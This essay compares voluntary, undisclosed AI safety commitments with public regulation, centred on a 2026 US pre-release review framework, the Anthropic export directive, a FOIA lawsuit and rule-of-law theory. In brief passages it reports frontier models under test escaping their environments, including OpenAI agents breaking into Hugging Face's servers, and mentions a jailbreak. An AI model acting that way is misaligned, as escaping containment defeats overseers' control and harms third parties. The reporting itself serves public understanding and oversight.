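# Voluntary, Undisclosed AI Safety Commitments Compared with Public Regulation

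## Two ways of setting rules for frontier AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build these models. Since 2023, governments have tried two broad ways of limiting the dangers. One is the voluntary commitment, a promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. The other is public regulation, which consists of enforceable rules made under legal authority and published before they apply.

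The choice became a dispute in the United States in the summer of 2026. On June 2, President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary process for examining frontier models before release. The agencies finished this review framework by the start of August. The White House planned to show it only to participating companies, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so its terms are undisclosed to the public.

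### Which models count

A model at the frontier of AI one year may be ordinary the next. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for lawmakers from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) described frontier models by their ability to reason through complex problems, write software, and power agents that use digital tools on their own. That description is adequate for general discussion, but a rule needs a threshold, the level of capability, computing power or revenue at which it begins to apply, and people have set quite different thresholds.

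In July 2023, seven companies made promises to the White House about their AI models. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* quotes the promises as applying to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which, read literally, excludes a model that only equals the best one on the market. The text in the government's archive, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers any generative model more powerful than the same company's own best.

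Other drafters have based their thresholds on the amount of computation used in training. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the AI governance consultant De Mooy cited an earlier US federal threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and a threshold of 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. This measure is attractive because developers can know it before training starts. But De Mooy pointed out that further training afterwards can change a model's capabilities without taking it over the threshold.

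Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, covers models based on their hacking ability. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests, which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models" subject to the review framework. Two sets of rules for frontier models can therefore apply to different models.

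### Why governments want to look before release

The most immediate worry is cyberattacks. CBS News explained in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that frontier models can find flaws in crucial software that people have overlooked for years. An attacker can exploit the same flaws that a defender would patch.

The worry about biological weapons is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser and so greatly increase the number of people able to make one. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment judged that the best models probably could not yet do this. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported shutting down several potential efforts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

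Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its operators intended. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models under test had reached beyond their test environments, as Infosecurity Magazine noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A review that starts a few weeks before release may come too late to prevent such harm, which can happen while the developer is still testing the model.

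The other two matter mainly because of their timing. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone who has them can remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. A company that keeps the weights can still withdraw the model, but only by cutting off its customers. Early access also gives defenders a head start. Under the June order, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners, the organisations allowed to use it before its general release.

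### Whether a rule binds, and whether anyone can read it

People debating the review framework often conflate whether a company faces legal consequences for ignoring a rule with whether outsiders can read the rule. The two vary independently, and by the end of 2026 the United States had an example of every combination.

| | Not binding | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | The review framework (July 31, 2026) | The export-control directive to Anthropic (June 12, 2026) |
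| Published | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 29, 2026) | California's SB 53 |

Companies may decline to take part in the review framework, and by its own terms the June order does not authorise a mandatory licence. Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or disclose who took part.

The Accord is just as voluntary, but Trump posted its text online. Leaders of six companies signed it and promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The text has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

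In June, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of the company's models. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called this step unprecedented. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and the public learned of the order because Anthropic announced it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published that month, said that the government had released neither the order nor its reasons and that it does not make letters of this type public. The department withdrew the directive on June 30.

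SB 53 is an ordinary statute. Anyone can read it, and the state can enforce it.

Neither distinction is sharp. De Mooy suspected that companies cooperated with the government before August because they expected resisting to be worse for them than complying. That guess is reasonable, because a company that has watched officials shut off a competitor's product may not feel free to refuse an invitation. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers, suggested that Congress look at how the directive might affect industry's compliance.

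Publication can also be partial. A government could publish the threshold, the standard a model must meet, the time limit, the results and the names of those taking part, while withholding the test items, which are the specific questions or tasks that examiners give a model. De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades, American officials have published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that trigger the rules, but kept their methods of assessment classified. The critics mostly accept partial publication. In September 2026, 28 advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework, but conceded in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that there might be good reasons to withhold some portions. The serious disagreement is therefore over whether to publish the standards and procedure, since hardly anyone is asking for the test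 items.

### From the 2023 promises to the Accord

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have people attack their models in search of dangers ("red-teaming"), to protect unreleased weights, and to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run. The White House published the text of these commitments, which the companies intended to keep until regulation on substantially the same subjects came into force.

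Ee and O'Brien, writing for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the companies had promised to look for dangers without saying how the findings would affect the decision to release. Ee and O'Brien left open the still relevant question of whether the promises would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

In the next round of promises, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write safety frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a document in which a company says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Carnegie primer describes the underlying idea as an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment or development until they are. For example, if a model could coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction,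 the company could release it only in a form that reliably kept even determined users from getting that help. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already published similar documents.

Undisclosed testing also began before 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service observed that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company. In August 2026, the government began withholding the rules of the process as well.

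The Accord of September 2026 returned to published promises. In December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to carry it out by hiring an external auditor by December 31 and aiming for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Like the 2023 text, which an earlier administration obtained, the Accord refers to later law, saying that it may make sense to codify the steps. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could still point only to proposed federal legislation on testing models before release.

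### The critics' three claims

The critics' case is really three claims, and one can accept any of them without the others.

One objection to voluntary rules is that they are too weak to control the danger. In *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), BBB National Programs asks what happens when oversight depends on companies choosing to take part. The Congressional Research Service named three possible gaps: major developers may decline, the criteria may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Only the first is specific to voluntary rules, because legislators can also define the criteria too narrowly or allow too little time. The objection therefore depends on whether companies join and whether they keep their commitments when doing so is expensive.

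The secrecy claim is that unpublished rules are defective even if every company follows them. A developer outside the process cannot predict whether its next model will need review. Small and open-source developers do not know the standard that their largest competitors have seen. Members of Congress cannot improve on a document they have not read, and customers cannot tell what passing the review means. Those 28 groups made several of these points and asked only for publication. They included Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, as well as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which generally prefer free markets. The same groups probably would not have jointly called for a licensing law.

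The formal-law claim is that only public regulation corrects both faults. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued to obtain the framework, objected in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the process had no legislation behind it. Anthropic made a related point about the June directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and clear. Both complaints rest on the rule of law, the ideal that power is exercised through general, public, stable rules that also bind officials. Its opposite is secret law, meaning rules or legal interpretations that a government applies but does not publish.

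This claim is the most demanding because of the word "only". It requires that law would work and that nothing less than law would. A published promise that companies reliably kept would disprove it. De Mooy does not go quite so far. She thinks published thresholds, time limits, criteria for access and a right of appeal would give the review legitimacy, and that the case for a statute becomes pressing if the government fails to supply them. The claim also needs to specify that the law be public, since the June directive had the full force of law but outsiders could not read it.

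### The case for quiet cooperation

There are reasonable arguments for voluntary and confidential review. Models change faster than legislatures act, and the Carnegie primer presents voluntary commitments partly as a way to try out rules before they become compulsory. Companies may show officials more when they expect confidentiality. Test items lose their value if they leak, because a developer's next model may learn the answers in training. An adversary could also learn from a published threshold which abilities the government fears. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that when Protect Democracy sued, officials argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of the company's Astra model "productive".

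Most of this supports keeping test items and company secrets confidential. It gives much less support to hiding deadlines, criteria for access or a right of appeal. The argument from speed is separate, because it counts against statutes even where nothing is secret.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The record of the review framework is the most direct evidence, but also the most limited. It covers only a few months, and outsiders must piece it together from the June order, press reports and court filings. They can establish what the government withheld, but they can hardly tell whether the undisclosed tests are any good.

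Audits of company promises can help test the claim that voluntary commitments are weak. An auditor can compare what a company promised with what it visibly did, though the company may have acted the same way without the promise. Outside auditors cannot check undisclosed commitments. Older industries have longer records, which sometimes allow a comparison between firms that joined a programme and firms that did not. It is unclear how far those results apply to a technology that changes within months. Historical cases of unpublished review can show how such arrangements fail or hold up under pressure, but they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate because the cases people remember are seldom typical.

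The secrecy claim needs legal and philosophical argument because it is partly about what a government owes the people it governs, which accident counts cannot settle. Such argument cannot predict how many accidents publication would prevent. Formal models can identify the conditions under which a promise holds or secrecy helps, but not whether real companies and agencies meet those conditions.

The first AI statutes provide evidence on whether legislators can write enforceable rules for frontier models and whether companies obey them. They are too recent to show whether they prevent catastrophes, which are rare in any case. Experiments and surveys can measure whether secrecy reduces public trust in a government, but the public's trust in a rule does not always match the rule's quality.

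## The unpublished United States review framework of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had breakthrough hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, traced the June order to that announcement. Less than two weeks before signing it, President Trump had postponed a ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in *Trump signs executive order*. The administration had also considered a 90-day review period, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, before settling on a maximum of 30 days.

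### What the June order set up

Section 3 of the order gave three departments 60 days to build the process: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. According to the Federal Register text, the Department of Commerce has only a consulting role. Commerce already had a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The James Madison Institute noted that many other leading developers had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting the centre test models before release. The order therefore moved the main responsibility from a civilian body to an intelligence agency. A civilian centre can publish its findings, whereas assessments from a classified process will normally stay secret.

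Under section 3(a), officials must first develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good models are at hacking, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director alone then decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency. Because only hacking ability counts, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but wrote poor attack code would not qualify.

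A developer can then choose to ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The company and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The 30 days in the order run only until the partners get access, although news reports often describe them as a month's review before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a company could wait much longer than a month before selling it to everyone.

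The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and nondisclosure that protect the company's model and trade secrets while officials have them. These conditions do not obviously cover the text of the framework. The Congressional Research Service still saw some risk for companies, because officials might ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and attackers would have reason to target the federal systems that held the answers.

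Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence. An analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and that the courts would quickly have stopped a permit system based on the order alone. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company that thought the NSA's director had wrongly designated its model could refuse to take part, but it could not rely on the order to challenge the designation in court.

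The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights read section 3 more favourably in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. It argued that any workable mandatory regime would need a government benchmark that can tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That is a fair point, since no regulator can enforce a threshold it cannot measure. But companies would want to contest a binding threshold, and a classified benchmark would make that difficult.

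The word "classified" appears in section 3(a), on benchmarking, but not in section 3(b), on the framework. This difference, which later became central to the dispute over publication, suggests that the drafters did not expect the framework to be classified. It does not settle the matter, because the order contains no promise to publish the framework and does not prevent officials from classifying it later.

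### The Anthropic directive and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened in the release of two companies' models before the framework was finished. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, ten days after the order. The ban on foreign users included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

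The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" notice, by which the department tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. An essay from the Harvard Law Review pointed out that this use of the rules raised the unsettled question of whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, four days after it took effect. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

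Public accounts of the shutdown conflict. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the models' safeguards. Officials presented their evidence verbally, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. David Sacks, a White House adviser, reportedly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, but Anthropic said that nobody had disclosed to it a jailbreak that produced a harmful result. According to a commentary from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, the government had reviewed and cleared the model before launch, and the shutdown came within 24 hours of a company's complaint. If that is right, a developer can cooperate with a review, pass it, and still have to withdraw the model.

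Mythos 5 returned first to a limited group of trusted partners. The government published neither their names nor its criteria for choosing them. The public regained access to Fable 5 after 18 days, when the department withdrew the directive on June 30. The Center for Data Innovation described the outcome as a settlement negotiated through private letters, which left no published standard for what had triggered the action or what had satisfied officials. It warned that companies might become less open about vulnerabilities if openness could lead to a recall. This warning is a reason to doubt that confidential dealings always encourage candour, though it is only a prediction.

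In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) concluded that the United States lacked both a standard process for judging security risks and proportionate remedies for them. Anthropic later drafted a federal bill that would let only a judge halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

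On June 26, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI replaced its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. It said publicly that the government had requested this, and Altman introduced the change with the words "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that going along with it was the best way to work with the administration towards wider access.

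On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. OpenAI released the model generally on July 9 (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). By then, the partners had had exclusive access for 13 days. On July 21, Google said it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

The GPT-5.6 episode is better evidence of how the review process works than the Anthropic directive is. OpenAI showed officials the model, let selected partners use it and then released it to everyone, which is roughly the sequence in section 3(b). The Anthropic directive was an emergency order under a different body of law.

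### The framework's first readers

On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had given feedback on a draft. The next day, officials went through the text with a larger group in Washington. Forlini's sources said Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended.

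Outsiders know of the contents mostly from people who had heard about these meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarised the press reports for the court. According to these reports, a covered frontier model is a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security, though the framework apparently does not clearly define either advanced capabilities or national security risk. This definition seems wider than the order, which mentions only hacking. During the 30-day review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

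All of this may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it against the framework's text. The court filing relies on Axios for most of these details, and later articles that repeat them do not independently confirm them.

According to the same reports, the framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. This is an odd gap if the aim is to catch dangers early, because review before release matters most when nobody can recall a model's weights afterward. The exclusion may have mattered little in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a clear lead and sold closed models, but it would matter a great deal if an open model reached the same level.

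Open-source developers had a further complaint. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that they had largely missed the preview, while the big companies had read the rules. That same month, the coalition of 28 groups asked for the rules to be published. Protect Democracy added that independent and open-source programmers seemed to have no way of becoming trusted partners. That could make the scheme less effective, because the partners get a head start so that people can repair software before attackers exploit it, and volunteers maintain a good deal of the software that critical systems use.

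Officials gave few reasons for withholding the text. The official who spoke to Axios said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. TechRadar reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the White House also argued that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. That reason applies to the benchmarks, but it does not explain why a company outside the August meeting could not learn how to request a review.

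According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the administration presented the voluntary design as a balance between American leadership in AI and concern about cybersecurity. The companies had a practical reason to take part in drafting, since they wanted to know early whether the models they were building would fall under the framework.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic unknowns, including who had access to the framework and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI had meanwhile put its Astra model through the review that Altman called productive. With no published criteria or results, outsiders could not judge whether the review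 had found anything or changed the model.

### The lawsuit for the text

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask federal agencies for documents. The group wanted the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July under another part of the June order. It sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and asked them to expedite it.

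On August 17, the National Cyber Director's office said it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records. The science office told the group to resubmit its request by another route. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not reply within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to speed up a request.

The group filed suit in the federal district court in Washington on September 1. It asked the court to order the agencies to complete their searches by September 15 and produce the records by September 30, with a written justification for anything they withheld. It said it wanted the procedure, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the criteria for granting or refusing access to models, but not classified information, the benchmarks or the capability threshold.

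The main argument for speed was that the information would quickly lose its value. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so several more would go through the review before an ordinary lawsuit ended. GOLD EAGLE also depended on liability protections in a cybersecurity law, which were due to lapse on September 30 unless Congress extended the law.

Protect Democracy also contrasted the unpublished framework with a recent accident whose details were made public. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the failure, and the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. They found that about 700 agents had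 taken part in the attack. Protect Democracy argued that researchers were now devising protections against a repeat without knowing whether the government's review tested for this kind of failure or required different measures.

The comparison shows that a company can publish a great deal about a serious security failure within weeks. It offers less support for publishing tests, because a report on a past incident does not reveal test answers to future models, but Protect Democracy had not asked for the tests.

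The science office released the first records, totaling 132 pages, in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the useful content blacked out. The pages did confirm that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then reached an agreement, and in a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, records of the legal authority, and anything the companies had received about GOLD EAGLE's terms. On October 30, the government refused to release any of these records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

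The National Cyber Director's office sent a letter on behalf of all four agencies, with an index describing each record. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the office wrote that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and was withholding every page because it could not separate out any part fit for release.

| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
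|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified information about national security. Exemption 3 covers material that another statute protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The government used Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, to withhold the messages about trusted partners, because officials had worked from customer lists that the companies had submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 covers several kinds of internal communication, and the government invoked it for presidential communications, deliberation before a decision and legal advice.

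The messages about trusted partners in the index begin on June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore already clearing partners for early access before the rules were finished. The "joint" choice of partners appears to work by companies sending in lists of customers and officials telling them which ones they have cleared. That is closer to an approval process than the order's word "collaborate" suggests, although the index does not record how often officials rejected a name.

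The record the government identified as covering its legal authority was a draft executive order containing discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. That discussion may refer to a statute, but the government has not publicly named one for the framework.

Some of these claims are stronger than others. Customer lists are ordinary commercial secrets, and a company might reasonably refuse to share one if it expected the list to be published. That is a reason to withhold names, but officials could still publish their criteria for choosing partners. The case for applying Exemption 5's protection for deliberation seems weaker, because the framework is finished and officials have already shown it to outside companies. The presidential communications privilege may still apply, since it can cover final documents.

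The national-security claim is the most surprising, given the official's remark in August, because Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified material. The official did not explicitly say that the framework was unclassified, but a reporter who had asked for the text would naturally have taken the remark that way. Protect Democracy also pointed out that officials had shown the framework to private companies, which they would not normally do with a classified document unless the people in the room had security clearances.

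One innocent explanation is that the official spoke imprecisely, and another is that somebody classified the document afterwards. A third is that only a few sentences about the benchmarks are classified, but then the government should have been able to release the rest. A judge could resolve this by reading the seven pages in private. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a ruling on the exemptions or of any further release.

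Protect Democracy asked for the rules and the participants, but not the test results. Even if it won everything it asked for, the documents would not show whether reviewers find dangerous flaws or whether companies fix them, though the seven pages might show whether the procedure is fair and the criteria are clear.

### How voluntary the review is

A company can legally refuse to take part, but people on both the right and left doubt that it is free to do so in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the June order had created an involuntary system of prior approval, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later reached the same conclusion. It conceded that no single step had created a licensing regime, but thought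 that the steps together amounted to one.

The GPT-5.6 release is good evidence for this view. OpenAI wanted to launch the model openly, changed its plan because officials asked, said it disliked the arrangement, and waited for approval. A company would not usually do this if the review were purely optional. Still, OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, such as giving defenders time or keeping officials' goodwill for later releases.

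The Anthropic directive is weaker evidence than the critics suggest. The Center for American Progress wrote that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. But if CEPA's account is correct, Anthropic had already let the government review the model, so the directive was not a penalty for refusing review. The Commerce Department could also have used its export powers without the framework.

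The directive gave companies the kind of reason to cooperate that De Mooy suspected. OpenAI's partners could use GPT-5.6 throughout its 13-day preview, while Anthropic's public customers lost all access to Fable 5 for 18 days. A delay like OpenAI's would seem minor compared with even a modest chance of a shutdown. This does not settle whether such pressure legally counts as coercion.

Since February 2026, the Department of Defense has tried to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can lose a company government business. The Center for American Progress linked the dispute to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate terms for the military's use of its models on classified systems. The two sides have been fighting over the designation in federal court.

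This dispute was about military contracts, so it does not show that the government punishes companies for staying out of the review. It does show that an AI company that resists the government on one matter may face serious consequences, and other developers will have noticed. The Center for American Progress also imagined a president giving one political party early access to a new model and denying it to the other. Nobody has produced evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the partners' names and the criteria are secret.

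The most useful evidence would come from a company that openly declined a review and then released a covered frontier model. If the government did nothing, the critics' case would look much weaker. There is no public example, but neither side has to disclose who takes part, so a company could have declined without anyone else knowing.

A single case also cannot separate the effects of secrecy from those of other events that summer. Within a few months, the administration introduced a voluntary review, withheld its rules, shut down one developer's models and fought the same developer in court. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview five weeks before the framework was finished, and might well have done the same under a published voluntary scheme run by the same officials. Publication would have let outsiders see what the government was asking for, but it would not by itself have made OpenAI freer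 to refuse.

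## Legal and philosophical arguments for published rules

Philosophers and judges developed most of the objections to unpublished rules long before frontier AI models existed. Some of these objections apply only when a government punishes people for breaking a rule, so they may not cover a scheme that companies can decline. Others apply to any standard that officials use in dealing with the public. The strength of the case against secrecy therefore depends partly on whether companies are really free to decline the review framework.

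### Why rules have to be public

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of what law requires. *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells the story of Rex, a well-meaning king who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex first decides disputes case by case, and nobody can find a pattern in his decisions. He then writes a code but makes it a state secret, and his subjects complain that they cannot know the rules.

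Each of Rex's failures corresponds to a requirement. Rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials should apply them as announced. Fuller thought that a government that failed completely to meet any one of these requirements would have no legal system, and that nobody could have a moral duty to obey a rule they could not know. His reasons were partly about respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) quotes his view that judging people by unpublished rules conveys indifference to their "powers of self-determination".

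Joseph Raz argued in a 1977 essay that rules should be published because law has to be able to guide people's conduct, and people cannot follow a rule they do not know. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife effective for both good and bad purposes. On this view, publishing a bad rule does not make it good. Raz also accepted that a government may sometimes have to trade the rule of law against other aims, and national security could be one of them.

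A developer has to plan training runs, release dates and customer contracts months ahead, and a possible 30-day review affects all of them. Even if the invited companies have read the framework and can plan around it, other organizations have to plan too. De Mooy pointed out that universities, health systems and banks also build on frontier models, and that Anthropic's customers learned in June that a government decision could cut them off without warning.

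According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Raz later came to think that a government acts arbitrarily when it is not trying to follow the law, and that it should act with a "manifest intention" to serve the people it governs. A confidential review may serve the public well, but the intention behind it can hardly be manifest when the public cannot read the terms.

In the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for policies that affect other people's rights. A policy is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat the policy by provoking everyone to resist it. One of his examples is a state that promises to help an ally but reserves the right to break its word when its own survival is at stake. Nobody would ally with a state that said this openly. Novak (2025) warns that scholars of global governance sometimes cite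 the wrong works for Kant's test.

Parts of the review framework can pass Kant's test despite their secrecy. An agency can announce that it examines models with unpublished questions, and the examination will still work. The White House has said that it is withholding the framework's text. The test would rule out a principle that officials could not admit to, such as clearing trusted partners faster for companies on good terms with the president, but nobody has shown that officials do this. Kant also warned that a policy that passes the test may still be wrong, because a government with overwhelming power can safely announce an unjust policy.

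### The framework against Fuller's eight requirements

| Requirement | Result | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| General | Apparently met since July 31 | Officials have a seven-page text, but they handled GPT-5.6 before finishing it |
| Public | Failed | Only officials and invited companies have seen the text |
| Prospective | Apparently met | No known case of officials applying it to past releases |
| Clear | Probably failed | According to press reports, it does not clearly define its main terms |
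| Consistent | Unknowable | Outsiders cannot compare its clauses |
| Possible to obey | Met for large companies | OpenAI put its Astra model through the review |
| Stable | Unknowable | Officials could revise it without telling the public |
| Applied as announced | Unknowable | Outsiders have neither the text nor a record of decisions |

Rex first failed on generality, by deciding everything ad hoc. The same could fairly be said of officials in June and July, before they had finished the framework. They now have a text, but it may still leave the choice of partners entirely to them.

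The government has a partial defence on publicity. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) summarises the second of the eight failures as failing to publicise, "or at least to make available to the affected party", the rules that party should observe. Officials could say they made the framework available to the affected parties when they went through it with companies in August. This defence works for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for a start-up that may build a covered frontier model next year or a volunteer who maintains critical software and wants early access.

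Fuller's requirement that rules be prospective is less of a problem. He worried mainly about punishing people under rules made after they acted, and the framework has no known penalties. However, some companies had probably begun training before July 31 on models that would later qualify for review, and they could not have planned for its terms.

The judgment on clarity relies on second-hand accounts, and the published text might be more precise. On consistency, the definition of a covered model in those accounts is broader than the one in the June order, but the seven-page framework may reconcile the two.

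A small developer might struggle to keep a model in a high-security environment and log every use, as the review reportedly requires. The developer can decline to take part, so the framework does not require the impossible, but in practice it may be open only to rich companies.

Fuller thought the last of his eight requirements, that officials act as the rules say, was the most complex. To check it, an outsider would need to know what the framework promises and what officials then did. If officials finished one company's review in ten days and took thirty over a competitor's, the difference might be due to how dangerous the models were or to how well connected the companies were.

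Failing to publish is therefore more than one failure out of eight, because nobody outside can check whether the secret text is consistent or stable, or whether officials follow it. Secrecy does not prove that the framework is bad. A published version might do quite well on the remaining requirements, and if so, the government is giving up an easy defence by keeping it secret.

### Whether a voluntary scheme is law at all

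Fuller and Raz were writing about law, and the review framework does not order companies to do anything. On some accounts of law, their arguments therefore do not apply to it. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), a set of teaching notes, contrasts Fuller with H. L. A. Hart, who thought that a rule counts as law if it passes the test that a society accepts for recognising law. The notes give the example of approval by Congress and the president's signature. The framework has not passed a test of this kind, so it would not count as law on Hart's view.

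But this objection can also count against the government. Andrei Marmor's *The Rule of Law and its Limits* divides the ideal into two demands, that governments rule by law and that the law be able to guide conduct. If officials effectively decide without law when a model goes on sale, they violate the first demand whether or not they publish anything. If they are only making an offer, they are not ruling and neither demand applies. Which of these cases applies depends on how officials and companies behave.

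Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, argues that an internal government document, whatever its title, is law if it sets out general rules that the relevant officials regard as binding on themselves. By this definition, the framework is law if officials feel obliged to stop after 30 days and to apply its criteria for choosing partners, even though companies can withdraw. It would also be secret law, because Manes counts a surveillance ruling as secret if the general public cannot read it, even if the government has shown it to telephone companies' security-cleared lawyers.

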